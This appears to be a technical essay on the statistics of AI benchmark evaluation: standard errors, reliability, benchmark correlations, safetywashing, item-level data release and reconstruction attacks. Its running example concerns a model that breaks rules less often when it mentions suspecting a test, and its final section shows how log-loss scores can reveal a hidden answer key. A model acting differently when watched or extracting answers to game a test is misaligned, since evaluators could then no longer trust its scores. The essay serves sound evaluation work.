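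Calculating r requires both models' item-level scores, which the owner of the test often has. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb for when nobody has published r. Using millions of item-level results, Wang compared all pairs of models on many tests and found that Var(A − B) is usually close to Var(A). For two equally accurate models, this means 2·Var(A) − 2r·Var(A) ≈ Var(A), so r is about 0.5, the value in Miller's invented example.

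The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because their scores are then closer to independent. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so assuming a correlation of 0.5 for rule-breaking would be risky, since two models might break rules in quite different situations.

Some evaluators already follow Miller's advice. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes using the paired comparison in inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations.

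### Related items

The ordinary standard error assumes that the items are independent, but in many tests they are not. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each of its 250 maths problems in ten languages. Anthropic explains in a summary of Miller's paper that several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number about different passages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

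Miller's remedy is to group related items into clusters and calculate a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and has almost no effect. If all the items in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as a single item.

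Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models. The last column shows how many independent items would be equally informative, which is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
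| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H but provides less information about a model's average. An outsider who knew only the number of items would conclude the opposite.

Adjusting standard errors for clustering can change the conclusion of a comparison. In Miller's fictional example, Dreadnought beats Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.37. With ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points for each model, the gap has a standard error of 1.0 and looks convincing. Clustering raises the models' standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5 and the gap's to 1.7, so the gap could easily be chance.

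On a test with clusters, the r in the paired formula should strictly be the correlation between the two models' cluster totals, after subtracting each model's overall average from its scores. The owner can more simply publish the clustered standard error of the gap, which Miller computes from the item-by-item differences. The owner should also publish the number of clusters, so that outsiders can see whether there are enough.

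### Different answers to the same item

Repeated runs of one item form a cluster too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. If pᵢ is the probability that it passes item i, the variance of its pass/fail scores has two parts:

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of a model's item scores in a single run has two parts, which Wang calls data variance and prediction variance. Data variance comes from differences between items, and prediction variance comes from randomness between repeated answers. Data variance as a share of the total is the reliability of a single run, R, which many papers call the intraclass correlation. R is also the correlation between two runs of the same model on the same items. If a model has a 90% chance of passing half the items and a 10% chance of passing the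 others, data variance is 0.16, prediction variance is 0.09, and R is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Measured reliabilities differ widely. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. For the 14 models with consistent settings, R ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether models can find and combine facts from several documents. On GAIA, a test for agents that use tools, the values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it was right 6.6% of the time.

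An improvement in accuracy can be trustworthy even if R does not improve, because R also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. A model with a 73% chance of passing each item has an R of zero, yet repeated runs would measure its average very precisely. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if R improves as well.

R also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. When Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, differences between items accounted for most of the total at a temperature of 0.2, while randomness accounted for most of it at 0.8. The total was about the same at both temperatures.

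Treating the K runs of each item as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)R). Suppose the running example has five runs on each of 200 items, for 1,000 in total, and R for rule-breaking is 0.5. The standard error of the 12% rule-breaking rate is then 1.8 percentage points, but the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives 1.0.

Zhou and colleagues found an error of about this size in their own data. When they pooled all the runs, the confidence intervals for results on new problems were about half the correct width. The intervals for results on the same 99 problems, where only the randomness in the answers matters, were about twice the correct width. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. An outsider who has the average and both parts of the variance can calculate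 either interval.

Extra runs make a single model's average only slightly more precise. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Extra runs help more when comparing two models, because the difficulty of the shared items largely cancels out, leaving the randomness between runs.

The companion page to Wang's paper, also called *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), shows this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, for 150 models from training runs. Averaging away all the randomness would reduce a typical model's standard error from 2.2 points to 1.8. It would reduce the standard error of the gap between two models far more, from 1.9 points to 0.22. Models from the same training run are closely related, so unrelated models should benefit less. But when Wang compared different finished models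 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, randomness typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error of the gap as item differences did. Enough repetition would therefore cut that standard error by more than half.

### How randomness weakens correlations

Suppose two models both have a 90% chance of passing the same half of the items and a 10% chance of passing the rest. They agree perfectly about which items are hard, but the scores from a single run of each would correlate at only 0.64. The models' luck is independent, so it adds nothing to the covariance of their scores. It does add to both variances, which lowers the correlation. In general, for two columns x and y,

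r(observed) = r(true) · √(Rₓ · Rᵧ)

where r(true) is the correlation between the underlying probabilities. The classical correction for attenuation reverses this:

r(true) ≈ r(observed) / √(Rₓ · Rᵧ)

An observed correlation of 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55.

If the scores are averages over K runs, their reliability rises from R to K·R / (1 + (K − 1)·R). For R = 0.5, five runs raise it to 0.83. A release therefore has to include the number of runs behind each score. Randomness in a predictor also shrinks regression coefficients. Randomness in the outcome makes a linear coefficient less certain but doesn't shrink it.

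The formula for the paired standard error needs the observed correlation, not the corrected one. Luck in the answers adds to the uncertainty about the gap between the two models' scores, and using the corrected correlation would understate that uncertainty.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the observed 0.30 has a standard error of 0.05, the corrected 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the correction and warns of this added uncertainty when reliabilities are low. It also notes that the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

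If the reliabilities are poorly estimated, the correction can give impossible results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two model-derived measures of training images, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. The paper recommends a cap on how much the correction can enlarge a correlation. With or without a cap, owners should publish the observed correlation and the reliabilities separately, so that outsiders can decide whether to trust a correction.

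### A check on real data

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected enough data to check the correction. They asked 15 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to roughly estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and recorded how many powers of ten each answer was off by. Most models answered each of the 529 items about 350 times, so averaging those answers removes nearly all the randomness.

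Two answers by the same model to the same item had errors that correlated at 0.906, which is the reliability. For answers by two different models, the correlation was 0.591. The correction gives

0.591 / √(0.906 × 0.906) ≈ 0.65

The errors averaged over each item correlated at 0.83 between models, but a few items with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure and made the correction seem to fall well short. When Fortuna and Bertalanič used ranks, limited every error to five powers of ten, or left out the extreme items, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.67. On 500 Science Olympiad questions, the correction gives 0.63, and the item averages correlated at 0.69 without any adjustment for extreme items.

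The correction removes only errors that vary from run to run. If the answer key is wrong or a judge always misreads a certain kind of output, the mistake recurs in every run and is counted as part of the model's reliable performance. It can also make two models look alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their items as possible answer-key errors, though removing them changed the models' shared error only slightly.

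### Two features of the same run

The correction assumes that the luck in one column is independent of the luck in the other. That is reasonable for two models that answer separately. It often fails for two features of the same run, because a model that happens to suspect a test may then behave differently. For such columns, it is better to split the covariance itself:

Cov(x, y) = covariance between item averages + average covariance within items

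Wang uses a similar split for pairs of models, where the second term is zero because their answers are independent. In the running example, the second term, the within-item covariance, would be very useful because it compares runs of the same item. This removes the effect of difficulty and every other property of the item, including ones nobody recorded. If difficulty fully explains the correlation of −0.107 between mentioning a test and breaking a rule, the within-item covariance should be close to zero, but if suspicion itself makes the model behave better, it should be negative. The covariance wouldn't settle the cause, since something else that varies between runs could affect both columns.

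### The extra numbers in a release

For a comparison of two models on one test, these additions come to eight numbers besides the two averages.

| Addition | How many | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of items, clusters and runs per item | 3 per test | Judging how far to trust the standard errors |
| Standard error of the average, allowing for clusters | 1 per model | A confidence interval for each average |
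| Reliability of a single run | 1 per model | Separating item differences from randomness, and correcting correlations |
| Correlation between two models' scores, or the standard error of their gap | 1 per pair of models | A paired comparison |

The last row grows quickly with the number of models, since 16 models form 120 pairs. Reliability is the only addition that requires extra runs, and a small pilot is often enough to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted R on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Abbas and colleagues use ten runs on each of 100 randomly chosen items.

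To study correlations within one model, outsiders also need the variances and covariances of the item averages. They can then subtract these from the overall figures to get the within-item parts. The running example needs only four more numbers: the number of items, the variance of the item averages for each of the two yes/no columns, and the covariance between the two sets of averages. This brings the total to 12. Difficulty is the same in every run of an item, so its variance and covariances don't need to be split.

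## What can one average per model reveal, and when does it mislead?

Developers and leaderboards publish an average score for nearly every model and benchmark. Outsiders can arrange these averages in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then correlate the columns. They can do this without anyone's cooperation and include proprietary models, because they need only the published scores.

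Zhu (2026) copied a public leaderboard in this way for *One Capability or Many?*. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the leaderboard, tests every model by the same procedure, so the scores are comparable across developers. In July 2026 the leaderboard had 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks that Zhu studied. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.

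Most such tables have large gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The team fitted one curve to all the scores it had:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every C and D would not change the predicted scores, so the team fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through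 other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. But the errors differ between model families. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

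### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of the variation in a table one number per model can capture. It works in four steps:

1. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With p columns, the total variance is then p.
2. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component.
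3. Divide its variance by p to get its share of the total.
4. Repeat for further components, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

With two benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and takes 90% of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference and takes the other 10%. If every pair among p benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

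r + (1 − r)/p

For Zhu's 12 benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, compared with an actual share of 79.4%. The shares depend only on the correlation matrix, so an owner could publish that matrix and let outsiders calculate the shares without seeing any model's scores.

Zhu also reports a different measure from a three-factor analysis, in which the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. This measure excludes variance specific to a single benchmark.

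Only the first of Zhu's components was larger than random data would produce, though the smaller ones may still contain some information. Zhu hid each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees. The 77% may be the more useful result for an outsider, because it means a withheld average is often fairly easy to guess from the published ones.

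### Why the first component's share varies so much

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller shares. Its corpus combines 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks for agents, which are models with software that lets them act. The team ran PCA once on five groups of benchmarks and several times on single benchmarks.

| | Zhu | Messier, groups | Messier, single benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
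| Rows | 96 configurations | 55 models | 162 to 169 models |
| Columns | 12 benchmarks | 5 groups | 9 to 28 benchmarks |
| Missing scores | None | Filled with the average | Filled with the average |
| First component | 79.4% | 54.8% | 25.0 to 33.5% |

Part of the difference between the two Messier results comes from the number of columns. If all correlations are 0.4, the formula above gives 52% for five columns and 42% for 28. Grouping benchmarks also raises the correlations, because an ability estimated from several benchmarks contains less noise and fewer quirks than a score on one.

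Filling in missing scores probably matters more. Suppose each benchmark has scores for a random fraction q of the models, and the average replaces the rest. Two benchmarks can vary together only across models with real scores on both, so their covariance is multiplied by q², while each variance is multiplied by q. A true correlation of r therefore appears as q·r, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 when half the scores are missing.

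In Messier, q was often far below a half. With a minimum of five models per benchmark, the table had 169 models and 28 benchmarks. Raising the minimum to ten left only 14 benchmarks, so about half of the 28 columns had fewer than ten real scores and were almost entirely filler. The strictest version still required only 20 real scores per benchmark, among 162 models. Krsteski and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks' rankings do not reduce to a single ordering. That may be true of agent tasks, which range from legal work to clicking through websites, but a share of 25% from a table this sparse is weak evidence for it.

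In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates from the five nearest neighbours and found that the first component explained about half of the variance, an intermediate figure. Models with high values on the second component tended to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. This component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI takes it as a little evidence about why benchmarks correlate. A single underlying ability may drive every score, or developers may work on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. The averages look much the same in either case, and a developer that neglects some skills is one of the few things that could help distinguish the two explanations.

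### Safety tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to apply this method to safety tests on a large scale. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score. This component captured 70.8% of the variance for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, orienting every test so that a higher result meant a safer model.

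Some tests that people had used to measure alignment correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two tests were about as close to capability as another capability test would be. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher score on such a test as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good.

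Later work got a different result for tests of what models choose to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its safety score. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' findings, because a test of whether people like a model's answers has little in common with a test of whether it takes unsafe actions besides the label.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked benchmark labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety tests meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, one factor explains 47% of the variance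 and three explain 77%. One benchmark correlates negatively with others in its group because it penalises models for refusing too much. An average over several safety tests is therefore less informative about a model than an average over several capability tests.

### Few models, related models and a shared trend

Correlations across models are often computed from very few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in other agents' records, with AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks itself. The rank correlation between recognising harmless records and avoiding harmful tasks was −0.64 over the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 over 18 models.

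The first result was not strong evidence, because with only seven models, a rough 95% interval around the correlation of −0.64 runs from −0.94 to +0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a similar example. Its capability score explains 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the task length models can complete. Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, explain 97%, but only about ten models have both a FrontierMath score and a measured task length, and the paper warns that high correlations come easily with so few.

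The models are also related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Ten versions of one model family therefore provide much less evidence about models in general than ten unrelated models would.

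Resampling whole families can account for this. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families. They repeatedly drew families at random, some more than once, and recalculated the correlations each time to see how much they varied. Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, and their near-zero correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also calculated correlations within each developer's models. The correlations between general knowledge and two measures of safe behaviour averaged −0.14 and +0.26, compared with −0.16 and +0.34 across all 40 or so models, so relatedness did not create the overall pattern in this case. It could easily do so in other data, because models of similar capability differed considerably in safety from one developer to another.

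Two skills can also correlate across models merely because both improved over the same years, since newer models are better at almost everything. If release date explains half of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated skills, and both rise over time, their correlation will be √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse results over a long period show higher correlations for this reason. This qualifies its finding, from a separate analysis of its benchmark data, that the median rank correlation is 0.79 within categories of benchmarks and 0.68 between them.

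In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Zhu subtracted from each benchmark the part that release date predicted, as a partial correlation does, and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With only one configuration per model, which left 89 rows, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

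The adjustment also removes real improvement in capability between earlier and later models, so whether to make it depends on the purpose. The adjusted correlation is the relevant one for choosing between models released in the same month, but someone forecasting next year's models may prefer the unadjusted correlation because it includes the trend.

### The ecological fallacy

Even with more models and better adjustments for time, a correlation between averages describes models, and it can have the opposite sign to the correlation between runs of any one model. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) found the same problem in the 1930 US census. Foreign-born people were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, with a correlation of +0.118. Yet states with a higher percentage of foreign-born residents tended to have a lower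 percentage of illiterate residents, with a correlation of −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine larger regions.

The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals behave from a correlation between group averages. "Ecological" here refers to groups that live in an area. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, gives smoking as another example. Countries whose people smoke more tend to have higher life expectancy because they also tend to be richer, but smoking still shortens smokers' lives.

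Robinson's explanation applies directly to evaluation records. A state's percentages come from the row and column totals of a two-by-two table, and those totals don't determine the inner cells, as in the running example.

Now suppose there are three models with 1,000 runs each, and the running example is Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that mention a test | 10% | 30% | 50% |
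| Runs that break a rule | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Runs that do both | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Rule-breaking when a test is mentioned | 0% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Rule-breaking otherwise | 6.7% | 14.3% | 26% |
| Covariance | −0.006 | −0.016 | −0.040 |
| Correlation | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

Within each of the three models, rule-breaking is less common in the runs that mention a test. An outsider who sees only the first two rows finds the opposite pattern across models. Every extra 20 points of test mentions goes with 6 extra points of rule-breaking, and the correlation is exactly +1. The outsider could easily but wrongly conclude that a model is more likely to break a rule when it suspects a test.

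Both facts can be true. Perhaps Model C had more training on agent tasks, which made it both more suspicious and more reckless. The across-model correlation correctly describes which models do more of both, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but it doesn't show how Model C would behave if it stopped suspecting that it was being tested.

### Splitting the covariance

The covariance over all 3,000 runs separates exactly into two parts. When every model has the same number of runs,

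total covariance = average covariance within models + covariance between model averages

To make the parts add up exactly, all these covariances divide by the number of runs or models instead of one less.

The within-model part is (−0.006 − 0.016 − 0.040)/3 = −0.0207. For the between-model part, the overall averages are 30% and 12%. Model A lies below them by 0.20 and 0.06, Model B lies exactly on them, and Model C lies above them by 0.20 and 0.06. This gives (0.012 + 0 + 0.012)/3 = +0.0080. The total is therefore

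−0.0207 + 0.0080 = −0.0127

The raw records give the same total. Across all runs, 2.33% do both, and 0.0233 − 0.30 × 0.12 = −0.0127. If the models had different numbers of runs, each model would be weighted by its number of runs.

It may seem odd that a between-model part of only 0.0080 produces a perfect correlation. The reason is that a correlation divides the covariance by the spread of the values, and the three averages differ from one another much less than individual runs do. Robinson's formula, rearranged, shows how the correlations combine:

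r = r_w · √((1 − ηₓ²)(1 − ηᵧ²)) + r_b · ηₓ · ηᵧ

Here r_w is the pooled correlation within models, and r_b is the correlation between their averages. ηₓ² and ηᵧ² are the shares of each column's variance that lie between models, 12.7% for test mentions and 2.3% for rule-breaking. The formula gives −0.150 × 0.924 + 1 × 0.054 = −0.085. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individuals, which is also why Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.20 over people to 0.77 over states and 0.95 over the nine regions.

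Publishing only the total would not be enough. If the models had broken rules in 6%, 24% and 42% of runs, with the same covariances inside each model, the between-model part would be +0.0240 and the total +0.0033. The pooled runs would then show a weak positive relationship that exists within none of the models, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Publishing both parts prevents the error, because the within-model part directly shows the relationship inside models. A developer that already publishes each model's number of runs and its two rates only has to add how many runs did both. Outsiders can calculate every number in the example from these counts, even if three competing companies publish them separately. Publishing each model's counts is also better than publishing the averaged within-model part, which would hide a model whose covariance had the opposite sign.

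The split removes only differences between models. Differences between items can mislead in the same way within a single model, but the within-item covariance described earlier removes them.

### The case for releasing every row

Each of these remedies requires someone to know in advance which extra number to publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for releasing the rows by default, whenever that is legally and ethically feasible. A release would include the items' content, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. The paper's OpenEval archive puts results from different sources into one format. Its coverage varies from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

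The paper also uses the archive to examine the quality of items. For each item, it correlates the models' scores on that item with their totals on all the others. Models that are strong elsewhere should do better on a good item. One item in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has a correlation of 0.84. Other items have correlations that are near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question could cause that.

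The paper also finds that four factors account for most of the differences between models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. To interpret the factors, the researchers gave GPT-5 the 100 items most tied to each one and then revised its descriptions. The factors seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, more than school subjects, and items from the same subject could belong to different factors. If this is right, average scores by subject, a breakdown an evaluator might naturally choose, would not show the main divisions.

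Messier provides further evidence that averages hide a lot. Its 1,000 legal tasks from HarveyAI-Lab each have between 23 and 194 checks, and an agent passes only if it satisfies every one. Agents passed in 0.17% of attempts, yet they satisfied 29% of the checks on average. An outsider who saw only the pass rate would think the agents had achieved almost nothing. Publishing the average share of checks satisfied as well is enough to correct that impression, without releasing any individual results. The two averages ranked the agents in nearly the same order, though there were only five agents.

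One of the two objections the item-level paper answers is that preparing data takes work. The paper argues that evaluators already have the responses, so they only need to convert, check and upload them, and shared software can do part of the conversion. It acknowledges that maintaining a common archive takes sustained effort from many groups.

The other objection is contamination. The paper adds to the earlier arguments for openness that outsiders could check a developer's claim that it removed test questions. This has some force, because researchers needed the test items to compare with the output of ERNIE's base model and show that it had memorised them. But the model could probably memorise them because they were public. Detecting a leak gives readers a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't make the test reliable again.

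The argument is therefore strongest when a benchmark's questions are already public and only the results are missing. For a private test, secrecy is still useful, so the argument depends on the paper's proposed safeguards. The paper's reply on contamination also doesn't help with dangerous items or users' private conversations, where the harm comes from people reading the text.

### Scores without questions

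An owner could instead release the result for each question without the question's text. Krsteski and colleagues do this for some of Messier's sources. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks users not to share its questions, so Messier contains only pass/fail results for it. A model can't learn a test's answers from item numbers and pass/fail results.

With such a table, outsiders can find items that strong models fail, calculate paired standard errors for any two models, and run a factor analysis. If the owner adds a code for each group of related items, outsiders can also calculate clustered standard errors. In the running example, the table would have 1,000 rows, with an item number and the two yes/no columns. Outsiders could use it to calculate the within-item covariance and to check things the owner hadn't thought of, such as whether a handful of items account for all the rule-breaking.

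Explaining a pattern is harder than finding it. The scores alone would have shown the clusters in the bAbI test, but linking them to particular animals required the answers, and releasing those would give away the answer key. The owner could replace each answer with an arbitrary code, so that outsiders could see that the clusters match the answers without learning what the answers are. This works only for features that the owner thinks to code, so part of the problem that full release was supposed to solve would remain. Outsiders also could not tell whether a negative item correlation came from a wrong answer key or from a question that strong models overthink.

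Outsiders would also have to accept the columns as they are. In the running example, a judge model may have labeled each run by whether it mentions a test, and nobody else can check those labels without the outputs. A table without text protects well against contamination, but a detailed table can still reveal things about individual records.

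## What can be worked out about individual records from published summaries?

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 412 of 500 test questions correctly, then withdraws a faulty question and reports 411 of 499. Neither total alone reveals how the model did on any single question, but an outsider who knows which question was withdrawn can subtract one total from the other and work out that the model answered it correctly.

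Summaries of small groups can reveal individual records without any subtraction. If a table lists average scores by difficulty and language, and only one question is both very hard and in Welsh, the average for that group is the score on that question. A summary of a group of any size also reveals individual records if it shows that all members have the same value. In the earlier example with three models, Model A mentions a test in 100 runs and breaks no rules in any of them. Anyone who knows that Model A mentioned a test in a particular run can therefore tell that it broke no rules in that run.

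Overlapping totals can reveal a model's scores on individual questions even when every group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose an owner publishes only the model's totals over three questions at a time: 2 right among A, B and C, 1 among A, B and D, 2 among A, C and D, and 1 among B, C and D. These totals add up to 6 and count each question three times, so the model got 6/3 = 2 questions right overall. Subtracting each total from 2 gives the score on the question it leaves out, which shows that the model got A and C right and B and D wrong.

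### Too many accurate answers

The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this kind of reconstruction works even when every total is somewhat wrong. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result for an attacker who knows everything about every row except one yes/no column. In the running example, this could be an outsider who can tell the 1,000 runs apart but doesn't know which of them break a rule. The outsider may ask how many runs in any chosen group break a rule, and each answer is off by less than 50. The attack has two steps:

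1. Ask about every possible group of runs.
2. Find any column of zeros and ones that is consistent with all the answers, allowing for errors of up to 50. At least one exists, because the true column qualifies.

At most 200 of the 1,000 entries in the guessed column can be wrong. If the column had zeros for more than 100 runs that broke a rule, the outsider would have asked about exactly that group of runs. The group's true count is above 100 and its count in the guessed column is 0, so no answer could be within 50 of both, and step 2 would have ruled the guess out. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 100 runs. In general, if each answer is off by at most αn, where n is the number of rows, the outsider gets at most 4αn entries wrong.

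Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, so Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical version that asks about random groups. The number of questions grows only in proportion to n, and linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of inequalities, finds a column that fits the answers. This version works only if the errors in the answers are well below √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 runs.

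An owner could exceed that limit by answering every question from a random half of the runs and doubling the counts. The sampling errors would be around √n, and nobody could recover the omitted half, but the answers might still reveal everything about the half that was used. Cohen and colleagues use this example to show that preventing reconstruction doesn't necessarily protect privacy.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that Dinur and Nissim assumed a strict limit on the errors, and that their theorem doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The first objection is less important, because later versions of the practical attack work even if a quarter of the answers have large errors. The second matters more for evaluations, since a typical release contains far too few numbers to determine the individual records. For 1,000 runs, the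 four counts of a two-by-two table can take about 168 million combinations, so they carry at most about 27 bits of information. No method could recover all 2,000 yes/no entries in the two underlying columns from those counts alone.

### Certainty about a few records

However, an attacker may need only one record. The US Census Bureau tested how much its published 2010 census tables revealed. According to Ted's *Research highlights*, a privacy consultant's review of recent attacks, the tables allowed only one possible reconstruction for 70% of census blocks, which contain 97 million people. This result depended on an enormous number of tables.

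*Generate-then-Verify* (2025) studied household records, which have many more columns for roughly the same number of statistics. Many different sets of households fitted the published figures for any given block, but the paper's attack still recovered some records with certainty. The attack first generates claims, for example that exactly one record in a block has a certain combination of values. It then checks each claim by searching for a dataset that fits all the published statistics but contradicts the claim. If none exists, the claim must be true.

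In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) attacked releases of census data that contained fewer statistics than people. Their method checks which values of one person's secret attribute are possible given the published statistics and, if there is more than one, estimates which is most likely. When they set it to flag people wrongly only 0.1% of the time, it correctly flagged 14% of the people it was looking for. They had replaced the secret attribute with random values, so the attack could not succeed just by using general patterns, such as age predicting income.

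The attacker knows a lot, including all the target's other attributes, that nobody else in the data shares them, and what similar data look like. Most targets also escaped detection at that setting. But the result undermines the assumption that a release too small to reconstruct the whole dataset is safe for everyone.

### When the recipient chooses the predictions

A test score is a summary too, and it can reveal far more than a count if the recipient controls what gets scored. Suppose an evaluator keeps a list of yes/no answers secret, lets outsiders submit a probability of "yes" for each question, and returns the log-loss:

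log-loss = −(1/n) · Σ log(probability given to the correct answer)

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a lower score is better. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that a single log-loss score can reveal every answer. The submitter chooses probabilities so that every possible list of answers would produce a different score, then looks up which list matches the returned score. The paper's smallest example has two questions, with probabilities of 5/7 and 11/13.

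| Correct answers | Product of the probabilities | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 55/91 | 0.25 |
| No, yes | 22/91 | 0.71 |
| Yes, no | 10/91 | 1.10 |
| No, no | 4/91 | 1.56 |

The submitter doesn't need to know the subject or even read the questions. Once they have the answers, they can get a perfect score on a second submission.

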